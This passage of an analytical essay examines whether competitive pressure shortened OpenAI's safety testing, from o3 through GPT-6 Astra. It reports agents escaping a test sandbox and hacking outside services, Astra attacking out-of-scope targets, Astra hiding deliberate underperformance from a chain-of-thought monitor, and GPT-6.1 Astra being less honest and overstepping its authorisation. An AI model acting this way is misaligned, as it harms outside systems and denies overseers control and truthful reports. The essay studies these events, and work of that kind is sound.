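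The reasoning is about marginal risk, the harm that one more model adds. If criminals can already get dangerous help from an unprotected model, blocking the same help in ChatGPT prevents less harm. But it may still prevent some, because ChatGPT has a huge number of users and may be better at the task. OpenAI itself would decide how much the risk had grown.

OpenAI included the condition about staying more protective than the rival to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". But the condition ties the minimum level of protection to the least careful developer. If several companies adopted the same rule, one reckless release could allow all of them to lower their safeguards towards that developer's level. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, and Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of OpenAI, both treated the clause as a sign of such a race. Marcus said that competitive pressure,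 not safety, governed the company's decisions.

A less prominent part of the framework also lets rivals influence OpenAI's decisions. Whenever the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, and OpenAI need not announce how much weight that risk was given. A rival's carelessness could therefore affect an ordinary release decision without anyone invoking the clause.

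The clause is public and deliberate, and it shows without relying on anonymous sources that OpenAI was prepared to make its requirements depend on others. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains it as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape". But the clause concerns what the company might do in future, whereas the *Financial Times* described what testers said was already happening. OpenAI had no reason to use the clause for o3, because it judged that the model did not reach high capability in any category.

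The clause also covers safeguards rather than testing time, and it does not depend on who is ahead. A developer well behind OpenAI could trigger it by releasing a dangerous model without safeguards, while a careful rival level with OpenAI could not. It therefore fits neither the neck-and-neck hypothesis nor the lagging one. It is closer to a point Emery and colleagues made about their race model, in which each developer has less reason to be careful when part of the danger depends on somebody else.

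### Whether OpenAI was still the leader

DeepSeek alarmed the American AI industry in January 2025 with R1, a cheap reasoning model that anyone could download, but it threatened OpenAI's prices and publicity more than its technical lead. DeepSeek was well behind OpenAI on the tasks that METR measures. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) ranked V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, below o1 for autonomous work. METR later found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable as the leading models of late 2024.

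Google was a much closer rival. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which went straight to first place on Chatbot Arena. OpenAI was therefore second on that measure among publicly available models while it was finishing its tests of o3. But it also had o3, which it had previewed in December 2024, so its leaders had reason to think they were level or ahead.

When o3 came out, it led Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released less than two months earlier, on METR's measure of how long a task a model can handle. o3 could handle tasks of about 90 minutes, compared with about 54 for Claude, according to *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, an online discussion that included METR staff. METR had found that this figure doubled about every seven months over the long run, and one participant put the recent rate at three and a half months. At those rates, o3's lead equaled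 between two and a half and five months of progress. o3 was also allowed to produce more text during a task, 16 million tokens (pieces of words) compared with 2 million for Claude, though a METR employee doubted that this difference mattered much.

That comparison leaves out Gemini 2.5 Pro, and early testing put the two companies' models roughly level in mathematics. The blogger thezvi, in *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You*, called o3 only modestly more intelligent than its predecessor but much better at using tools. OpenAI was probably narrowly ahead on 16 April 2025 and a close second the day before, not counting the model it was about to release. It was never clearly behind, so the lagging hypothesis cannot explain the rush its testers described.

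The neck-and-neck hypothesis fits the evidence better, but not in every detail. The press summaries name Meta and DeepSeek alongside Google, although neither was level with OpenAI. Pressure from several competitors at different distances fits the models of Gan and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which both the number of rivals and the gap to the nearest one matter.

METR's testing windows, the only ones with published dates for both releases, also did not shrink as rivals got closer. When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, no rival had a reasoning model on the market, and METR had two weeks with the new models. By April 2025 Google had caught up, and METR had at least as long with o3. However, one evaluator's access is a small part of a company's safety testing, and OpenAI may have shortened its internal work at the same time.

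## GPT-5.2, December 2025: a release after Google had moved ahead

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, its leaders had reason to think they were level with Google or ahead. That was harder to believe by late November, after Google released Gemini 3 Pro and overtook OpenAI's models on Chatbot Arena. Google led most of the site's rankings, though Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was first in coding, according to the TechCrunch report *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*.

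### The "code red" memo

On 1 December, about two weeks after Gemini 3 came out, Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) described the memo in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, which Low (2025) reposted. Altman told staff to pause side projects, such as the video generator Sora, for eight weeks and concentrate on ChatGPT. He wanted the chatbot to be faster, more reliable and better at adapting to each user, according to Fox Business's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman issues ‘code red’ to bolster ChatGPT’s quality*.

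The memo is unusually direct evidence of how OpenAI's leaders saw their position in the race. Altman wrote that "we should be at the top of things like LM arena", as the site was then called. He proposed to get there by training more on data about which answers users prefer, the kind of training that had helped make GPT-4o flatter people.

He did not think OpenAI was far behind. Fortune (2025) reported that he promised in the memo to release a new reasoning model the following week that beat Gemini 3 in internal tests. As with GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI's position against its rivals depended on whether one counted the model it was about to release. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company had used the same label before to make staff focus on one goal.

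Outside tests support the view that OpenAI had been close behind Google, since they show that it caught up with a single release, GPT-5.2. The model tied with Gemini 3 Pro at 73 points on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, as the blogger thezvi noted in *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*. The two also tied at 62 on the firm's coding index, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 60, according to *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*.

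### Did OpenAI bring the release forward?

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, ten days after the memo and less than a month after GPT-5.1. The Verge had reported that the company was bringing the release forward to about 9 December, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Reportedly Fast-Tracks GPT-5.2 for ChatGPT After ‘Code Red’*. Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's products, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular".

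Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that some business customers had been trying the model for several weeks, so OpenAI must have had a working version before the memo. One early tester, Matt Shumer, said he had had access since 25 November, 16 days before the launch. OpenAI therefore probably didn't build GPT-5.2 in a panic over Gemini 3, but it could still have brought forward the launch of a nearly finished model.

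Schechner and colleagues also reported that executives overruled some employees who wanted to postpone the release. This differs from the GPT-4o case because these employees wanted more time to make the model better, and the article does not mention a request for more safety testing. The reporters would probably have included a safety complaint about GPT-5.2 if they had heard one, since they discuss safety elsewhere in the article, including staff warnings that heavy use of data on users' preferences could make a model unsafe.

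In the "Rush Job" section of *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, thezvi pointed out that the dissenters might have been three people out of 25, and found no sign that OpenAI had acted recklessly. Simo said the company releases models only when it is confident staff have followed its safety protocols. She had an obvious interest in saying so, but no published account contradicts her on GPT-5.2 the way anonymous testers contradicted OpenAI on o3. There is no good evidence that OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2's safety testing.

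### What OpenAI tested, compared with GPT-5

There is little direct evidence of how long the testing took, either. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the tests of GPT-5.2 but gives no dates or durations. If the company's own testers received the model no later than Shumer did, they had at least 16 days, about twice as long as the Preparedness team had for its final tests of GPT-4o.

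OpenAI had published much more about its testing of GPT-5 four months earlier.

| | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology tests | 5 | 4 |
| OpenAI's hacking tests | 2, including 5 simulated network attacks | 3, including 9 simulated network attacks |
| OpenAI's tests of AI research skill | 6 | 4 |
| Outside organisations that tested the model | 9 | 2 |
| Durations given | Several, from one week to three weeks | None |

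OpenAI reported that more than 400 outside testers spent over 5,000 hours on GPT-5. METR's work took three weeks, and Microsoft's security team attacked several checkpoints over several weeks. Nineteen biologists had ten days to find jailbreaks that would help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI considered the information in 3 of their 46 reports practically useful, and said its monitoring software would have blocked all 3. The UK AI Security Institute found one jailbreak that got past every safeguard, and OpenAI was still working on a fix when it published the results.

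GPT-5.2 had only two named outside testers. The security company Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, set it hacking challenges, and Apollo Research tested it for deception. Apollo found it broadly similar to other recent models and unlikely to be capable of causing a catastrophe by scheming.

The reduction in outside testing is less alarming if GPT-5.2 was a small step. OpenAI protected it with largely the same safeguards as GPT-5, so much of the earlier work on jailbreaks still applied. It also treated both models as having high capability in biology, so the strictest safeguards were already in place there. In hacking and AI research, GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model OpenAI released on 19 November. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists no evaluation of GPT-5.2, but METR had assessed Codex-Max only three weeks earlier and called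 it a "low-risk incremental improvement". The European Code allows developers to go without external evaluators for a similar reason.

GPT-5.2 improved more at ordinary office work. On OpenAI's own test of professional tasks, it matched or beat human experts 70.9 percent of the time, up from 38.8 percent for GPT-5. So the argument that little had changed holds for the dangerous abilities OpenAI measured, but is weaker for abilities it did not measure.

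The capability tests may have been weaker for GPT-5.2 than for GPT-5. For GPT-5, OpenAI listed special training among its elicitation methods, for example to create a version that does not refuse harmful requests, but for GPT-5.2 it mentioned only prompting and scaffolding. GPT-5.2 scored lower than earlier models on a test of hands-on laboratory knowledge because it refused more questions. If every refusal had counted as a correct answer, it would have scored 83 percent, above the experts' consensus score of 80 percent. OpenAI may have used special training for GPT-5.2 without mentioning it, and the refusals did not lead it to use weaker safeguards because the biology rating was already high.

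OpenAI also launched GPT-5.2 Instant, the faster version, knowing that it resisted jailbreaks less well than its predecessor. OpenAI traced some of the failures to faulty grading and promised to investigate the rest for future updates. With a longer testing window, it might have fixed those before launch. But GPT-5.2 Instant still did better than the October version of GPT-5 Instant, and companies with no close rival also release products with known faults.

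OpenAI improved on one earlier practice by basing GPT-5.2's ratings for hacking and AI research on final checkpoints. Critics had faulted it for testing earlier versions of its previous models.

The pace of releases is a better reason for concern than anything in the GPT-5.2 results. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 came 22 days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and the coding version, GPT-5.2-Codex, followed a week later. Neither interval is long enough for the four weeks of testing in the European guidance. Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025) reported that OpenAI develops several models at once, so it can overlap their testing windows. That works only if it has enough testers, and thezvi doubted that a company releasing a model every month could give each one proper attention.

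### GPT-5.3-Codex and California's safety law

The next dispute was about missing safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, another coding model, on 5 February 2026, the same day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as having high capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) calls this a precaution, because the model passed the thresholds on all three hacking tests and the company could not rule out that it was dangerous. The model completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex.

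OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires extra safeguards for models with high hacking ability, to stop the model itself from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI broke this rule, saying it appeared to have released GPT-5.3-Codex without those safeguards.

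OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the extra safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company's tests had indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, and its Safety Advisory Group had concluded the same. OpenAI did not rely on the clause that lets it lower safeguards after a rival's reckless release.

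Two parts of this defence are weak. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and was using substitutes. It also wrote in the system card that the model's results in the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", although the improvement may still fall short of the level that matters. On Apollo's tests of its ability to sabotage AI research, the model scored 0.88 out of 1, up from 0.75 for GPT-5.2, and did better than human experts. Apollo warned that such gains weaken any safety argument based mainly on what a model is unable to do. Apollo used short tasks and told the model to commit sabotage, so the results do not show that the model would do so unprompted or escape detection.

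Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy group Encode, said the rules did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that if they were ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. This criticism is fair even if OpenAI's reading is correct, because a company that interprets its own rules while launching a product has a reason to prefer the lenient reading.

The dispute matters legally because of SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026. It requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids misleading statements about whether they have done so. Penalties could run into millions of dollars. OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied. The state attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating the allegation.

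If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI did less safety work than its own rules required. That would count as cutting corners only if the aim was to release sooner. OpenAI had a motive to do so, because it was trying to win back the lead in coding. But it also spent months building safeguards against human misuse of the model, and it delayed full access through its API, which lets other companies build the model into their software. Fortune (2026) reported that the delay would keep people from automating the model at scale. A company concerned only with beating Anthropic would not have delayed that access.

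### What to expect of a close second

The neck-and-neck hypothesis makes the same prediction for OpenAI in December 2025 as in May 2024, because the gap was small both times. In the public-information model of Armstrong and colleagues, losing the lead should matter little once the gap is small. With enmity at 0.5, a leader whose lead shrinks from 0.4 to 0.05 cuts its safety level from 0.8 to 0.1. If it then falls 0.05 behind, its safety level drops only to 0.05.

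Read strictly, the lagging hypothesis predicts no corner-cutting here, because OpenAI was not clearly behind. But OpenAI's leaders may have felt further behind than they looked from the scores. Schechner and colleagues wrote that OpenAI might be unable to pay for its huge computing contracts if rivals kept taking its customers. Altman later said that in pretraining, the first stage of building a model, "we fell behind where we wanted to be", according to ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down*. A company in that position resembles the laggard that gambles in Stafford and colleagues' model. Evidence of rushed safety testing would therefore have fitted both hypotheses.

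The lack of such evidence counts slightly against both. OpenAI clearly felt threatened, but its known response was to move people and computing power away from Sora and advertising. In most race models, a developer can speed up only by giving up safety, but a large company can cut its side projects first. OpenAI may also have cut back on safety work, as it published too little about the timing of its tests to rule this out.

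OpenAI's behaviour after it caught up could better distinguish the hypotheses. Stafford and colleagues predict that a gambler becomes more careful once it is level with its rivals, while the neck-and-neck hypothesis predicts that the pressure continues. OpenAI was roughly level when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project's allegation about that release would therefore favour the neck-and-neck hypothesis if OpenAI left out required safeguards to save time, but nobody has produced evidence of that motive.

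## GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026: a delay and a cancelled release

OpenAI delayed its flagship model GPT-6 Astra by up to four weeks in the summer of 2026 and cancelled the release of the next one, GPT-6.1 Astra, that September. Its race with Anthropic and Google was about as close then as when it released GPT-4o and o3. The two decisions suggest that close competition does not always shorten safety testing at OpenAI.

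### The race in the summer of 2026

The three companies all released flagship models that autumn, some within days of one another. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Within hours, according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), OpenAI announced that Astra, its next flagship, had reached the highest risk level for hacking. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

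Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) describes OpenAI as trying to regain the initiative, and reports its claim that Astra surpassed Anthropic's best models. OpenAI was therefore in much the same position as before GPT-5.2. Among publicly available models, its best was level with or slightly behind its rivals', and by its own account Astra put it ahead. Google was close too, and by late November its best model led the Arena ranking.

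Jacob Coxon, a researcher who announced on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic, did not think the race had eased. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Curi, Mills and Fried, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

### A government request and a security breach

The first pressure on OpenAI to slow down that summer came from the US government. On 24 June Altman told staff that the government wanted the company to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of trusted partners first, with officials approving access "customer by customer". *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch. The request grew out of talks with the White House offices for cybersecurity and science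 policy, which worried about how such a model could be misused. A staggered launch limits who can misuse a model in its first weeks, but it does not by itself lengthen the testing before release.

In July, OpenAI's agents (models that use software tools to act on their own) broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI staff told *Wired* that pressure to ship had made the breach more likely. If they were right, the breach supports the neck-and-neck hypothesis, because it would mean OpenAI became careless during a close race. But pressure to ship can also come from customers or investors, and people tend to blame accidents on things they already disliked.

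One known weakness fits the staff's account. Before the breach, OpenAI monitored its agents in everyday internal use and in its leading training runs, but not in every training run and test where models used tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains this gap and estimates that the new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitors. Safety and speed were therefore competing for the same resource, as race models assume. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, described paying close attention to agents' logs as "101 of agent monitoring".

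### The four weeks before Astra's release

After the breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that this was the first time the company had paused development over safety. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key part in the breach.

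Astra had no part in the breach, but on 7 August OpenAI said that after running its own tests it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking capabilities. It would expand safety testing and stop any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Under the Preparedness Framework, a model is critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on them from a general instruction. Forlini reported that the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level.

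On 18 August OpenAI announced that its largest planned training run was still on hold, and that many Astra workloads would stay paused until staff had moved them to more secure systems. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* suggests this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability. OpenAI slowed down without any assurance that Anthropic, its closest rival, would do the same. Four days before the announcement, Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

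OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and confirmed the critical rating on 1 September. It announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that only a small group of testers would have access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities at first, with vetted defenders to follow.

| What OpenAI delayed | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | After the July breach | 14 days |
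| Its largest training run | On hold on 18 August, restarted on 28 August | At least 10 days |
| Astra's release, counted from the first warning | 7 August to 3 September | Up to 27 days |
| A successor to Astra, counted from the cancellation of GPT-6.1 | 28 September to mid-November | About 7 weeks |

The 27-day figure for Astra is an upper limit, because OpenAI might not have been ready to launch the model on 7 August anyway. The July pause may have added some days before that. Even so, 27 days is more than half of the seven weeks that a typical model had held first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index since GPT-4.

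### Who tested Astra, and for how long

OpenAI's own staff had Astra for more than 27 days, since they had already run hacking tests on it by 7 August. That is close to the 20 working days in the European guidance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that some outside testers had far less time.

Apollo Research had three days with a nearly final version of Astra, but had fast access to a version whose chain of thought it could read on only two of them. The UK AI Security Institute also had limited time, and could not complete its tests of whether Astra can evade monitoring during long tasks. SecureBio, a nonprofit, tested the model's knowledge of biology, and Irregular tested its hacking ability. Gray Swan, a security company, tested whether instructions hidden in web pages and files could hijack it. Four private red-teaming organisations searched for jailbreaks and found none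 that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

OpenAI spent much of the extra time securing its own systems, extending its monitoring and improving safeguards. For a model that might attack systems during its own training, this safety work may matter more than another week with an outside evaluator, but it didn't give outsiders a better chance to check the results. Apollo had three days, half as long as METR had with the later version of o1-preview in 2024, so Astra would count as a rushed release if judged only by outside testing time.

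Much of the remaining testing was automated. In one part of its automated search for jailbreaks, OpenAI used an estimated 200,000 hours of chip time just to run the model being tested, or about 23 years on a single chip. The test most relevant to the critical rating was also largely automated. OpenAI's experts told Astra to break into a widely used browser and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra broke into a version that lacked some protections after 29 hours, and into the official version after another 12.

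Irregular's results were less striking. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship, but it did not break into any fully protected target. The critical rating therefore rests mainly on OpenAI's own tests, and the company chose the interpretation of the evidence that required it to do more.

### Whether OpenAI released Astra too soon

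Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol in most of OpenAI's tests. When the company replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, staff gave the models extremely difficult hacking problems and planted an easier, forbidden target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target in more than half of the runs and Astra in none. Astra also refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent.

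These results are reassuring only if Astra behaves the same way when it does not suspect a test. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41 percent of samples, compared with 28 percent for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way, given this awareness and the short testing window.

The UK institute found misbehaviour when it gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. In 60 of 499 runs, the model attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by trying to slip malicious code into a public software project. When the instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet, this happened in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, so it might be more restrained in a real one. But the institute noted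 that other companies' models had called parts of their surroundings simulated before real incidents.

OpenAI's monitoring had also become less reliable. Astra can control what it writes in its chain of thought much better than GPT-5.6 Sol can, and its reasoning less often contains signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI told both models to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor reading the chain of thought caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate mistakes but less than 11 percent of Astra's. If Astra tried this on its own, OpenAI wrote, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* also notes that a model can do better on tests of behaviour while becoming harder to monitor.

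OpenAI answered that the monitoring failures came mostly from tests in which it had instructed the model to hide, and that Astra was more likely than its predecessor to respect restrictions. The second claim is weaker than it looks, because it relies on tests that a model could distort if it knew it was being evaluated. OpenAI's own *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, said that the company needed ways to check a model's intentions other than reading its chain of thought.

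There are signs that OpenAI hurried at the end. It was still doing a new round of red-teaming on 1 September and released the model on 3 September. On 6 September, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. On 9 September, OpenAI revised the system card to explain more fully what its alignment tests could not show.

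With more time, the UK institute could have finished its tests and Apollo could have examined the model properly. The extra time would probably not have solved the monitoring problem, whose cause OpenAI was still investigating. OpenAI did not break its current rules, which are looser than those of 2023. Its leadership judged the safeguards sufficient, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group.

A close race may therefore have helped determine when the delay ended, even though it did not prevent the delay. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the length of such efforts would depend on "market pressures" and on how hard it is to verify alignment. OpenAI launched Astra two days after Anthropic launched Fable 5.1, much as it had launched GPT-4o one day before Google's conference. The timing is only suggestive in Astra's case, because no insider has said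 that the rival's launch date mattered.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that on 28 September OpenAI cancelled the model, which it had planned to release in October and might have announced at its developer conference the next day. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two evaluations, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026). One tested whether the model stayed within what users had authorised, and the other tested whether it reported its own actions truthfully.

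Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Ha (2026, *OpenAI scraps launch of latest model over security concerns*) that a model that gives up at every obstacle is lazy, but one that never gives up may get round obstacles that somebody put there on purpose. GPT-6.1 was less lazy than its predecessor but "didn't quite meet the bar" on authorisation and honesty.

This is the clearest case in OpenAI's record of test results stopping a release. In September 2026 the company cancelled a launch within about a month of the planned date because of what its testers found, whereas in May 2024 it had invited staff to GPT-4o's launch party before the final tests began. The explanation for the cancellation comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in looking principled. But it had little to gain by telling customers that its newest model was more deceptive than the one they were using, and it could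 have postponed the launch without giving a reason.

### Why OpenAI slowed down in a close race

The most direct explanation is that an accident had become more damaging to OpenAI, even though its rivals were as close as ever. In most race models, a disaster hurts every developer equally, but this breach mainly hurt OpenAI and the breach's victims. Experts told Fortune that the computing costs of OpenAI's investigation alone were probably between $4 million and $15 million. That is a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size, and the research delays and loss of trust probably hurt it more.

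Several people responsible for safety had recently left OpenAI, including Johannes Heidecke, who had defended the testing of o3. Freedman argued that more researchers would have left without a pause. Asked about executive departures, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said they were not unusual. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. A second breach just before the sale would have been especially damaging, but so would falling behind Anthropic, which was preparing its own sale.

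OpenAI's actions in August fit this explanation well. It slowed its internal training, which customers do not see, and built a new test around the behaviour that had led to the breach. In September it cancelled a model for overstepping its authorisation, a failing of the same kind. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Even without the breach, it would have had to deal with Astra's critical rating.

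OpenAI may also have learned that its models were more dangerous than it had thought. Brockman wrote that the breach showed "we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models", according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a high enough risk can make both the laggard and the leader hold back. But every developer could have learned the same lesson, and Anthropic, whose models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, said it had no need to pause. The difference suggests that having the worst accident influenced OpenAI's response, although Anthropic attributed its own decision to better safeguards.

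Government attention may also have discouraged rushed releases. The Trump administration had effectively forced Anthropic's Fable off the market for most of June over security concerns, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic lost about as many days as OpenAI did to the Astra delay, and a forced withdrawal is worse for customers than a late launch. Both companies also faced a voluntary federal review whose details were not public. After the breach, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut down their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

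Officials asked for the staggered launch of GPT-5.6, so fear of them explains that decision, and it probably contributed to the limits on Astra's hacking abilities. It is a less convincing explanation for the rest of what OpenAI did. By September the administration was arguing against a slowdown. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September that "We can't pause" because China would not, and Ha reported that Trump opposed slowing AI development. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 less than three weeks after Bessent's remark, on the eve of a meeting between Trump and AI executives. It cited concerns about the model's honesty and obedience, whereas the officials who intervened in June had worried about criminals using such models.

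The cancellation may have had some political value, because OpenAI was calling for coordinated limits on AI development and an example of restraint made that call more credible. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, warned in September that technology companies have often asked for one thing in public while paying lobbyists to seek the opposite. The political value could explain why OpenAI announced the cancellation so openly, but it explains less well why the company gave up a finished model.

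A lawsuit, however, alleges that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX illegally agreed to slow AI development together. If they had, no company would have feared losing ground, so the race would not have been meaningfully close. The events of August do not fit such a pact, because OpenAI slowed down while Anthropic publicly declined to and then released a new model first.

The third explanation, that OpenAI lost little by cancelling an interim model, fits GPT-6.1 Astra but not GPT-6 Astra. By 28 September GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for 25 days, and OpenAI had released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before. Curi and colleagues reported that on 8 September OpenAI had also announced that a stronger, still unreleased model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Jain said that other models meeting the company's safety bar were coming soon, and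 GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November. Since GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October, OpenAI went without an improved flagship for between two and six and a half weeks.

In August OpenAI had no such advantage. It called Astra a generational leap, and until Astra launched, its best product was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was involved in the breach. Delaying Astra put first place at risk, but OpenAI delayed it anyway. The accident and the critical rating best explain that decision. The September decision was much easier because a successor was close.

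These cases fit only a weaker form of the neck-and-neck hypothesis. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader in a close race can still be careful if losing one round matters little, which describes GPT-6.1 fairly well. Explaining the Astra delay requires a change to the model, because a developer that bears more of the harm from an accident will take more care at the same gap. Neither decision gives much support to the lagging hypothesis. OpenAI was never clearly behind, so that hypothesis predicts normal care, but OpenAI took more care than it had with earlier models.

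### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded" assessors, whose staff would work inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. OpenAI set out the terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes its findings independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication.

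This could remove the main weakness of Apollo's work on Astra. An assessor already inside the company could follow a model through training instead of waiting for a nearly final version and fitting its tests into three days. It could also see how the company's own tests are going and ask for data that outsiders would not know existed.

The limits matter most when a release is close. An assessor can examine only what the agreed scope covers, which may exclude a risk that neither side foresaw. A requested delay of a few weeks could also push a critical report past the launch date, and in late 2025 OpenAI was releasing models less than four weeks apart. The public would then learn of a rushed test only after the model was in use, as happened with GPT-4o.

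## Anthropic and xAI: what other developers did when behind and when level

OpenAI was never clearly behind when it made the releases described so far, so its record cannot show how being behind affects a developer. Anthropic and xAI provide some evidence. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and it has been behind OpenAI, level with it and, by some accounts, ahead. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and it began competing when GPT-4 was already on sale.

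### The chatbot Anthropic held back in 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022. It did not release Claude to the public until 14 March 2023, months after ChatGPT and on the same day as GPT-4. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, an essay from that month, the company said it had chosen to use the model for safety research first because it did not want to speed up AI progress by showing what such models could do. It released Claude once publicly available models were closer to it in capability. According to a 2024 profile in *Time*, Anthropic had also wanted to do more safety testing and had feared setting off a race. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, told the magazine that he thought the decision was probably right but not clear-cut.

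Claude compared well with the chatbots the public could use in 2022. But OpenAI finished training GPT-4 that August, so Anthropic was behind in capability, whether or not it knew. The lagging hypothesis predicts that a developer that is behind will hurry its model out, but Anthropic held Claude back. If its leaders believed they were level with OpenAI, their restraint counts against the neck-and-neck hypothesis.

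Caution may not fully explain why Anthropic waited. It seemed to have little to lose at the time, since even OpenAI's staff expected few people to use ChatGPT. Anthropic was also a young research company without a consumer product, and it would have struggled to serve millions of users. It published its reasons only after ChatGPT had started a race, when the decision to hold back looked far-sighted.

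Anthropic also cared about winning. In April 2023 TechCrunch reported that the company had suggested in a pitch to investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch. In models of AI races, this winner-takes-all belief makes a small gap between developers dangerous.

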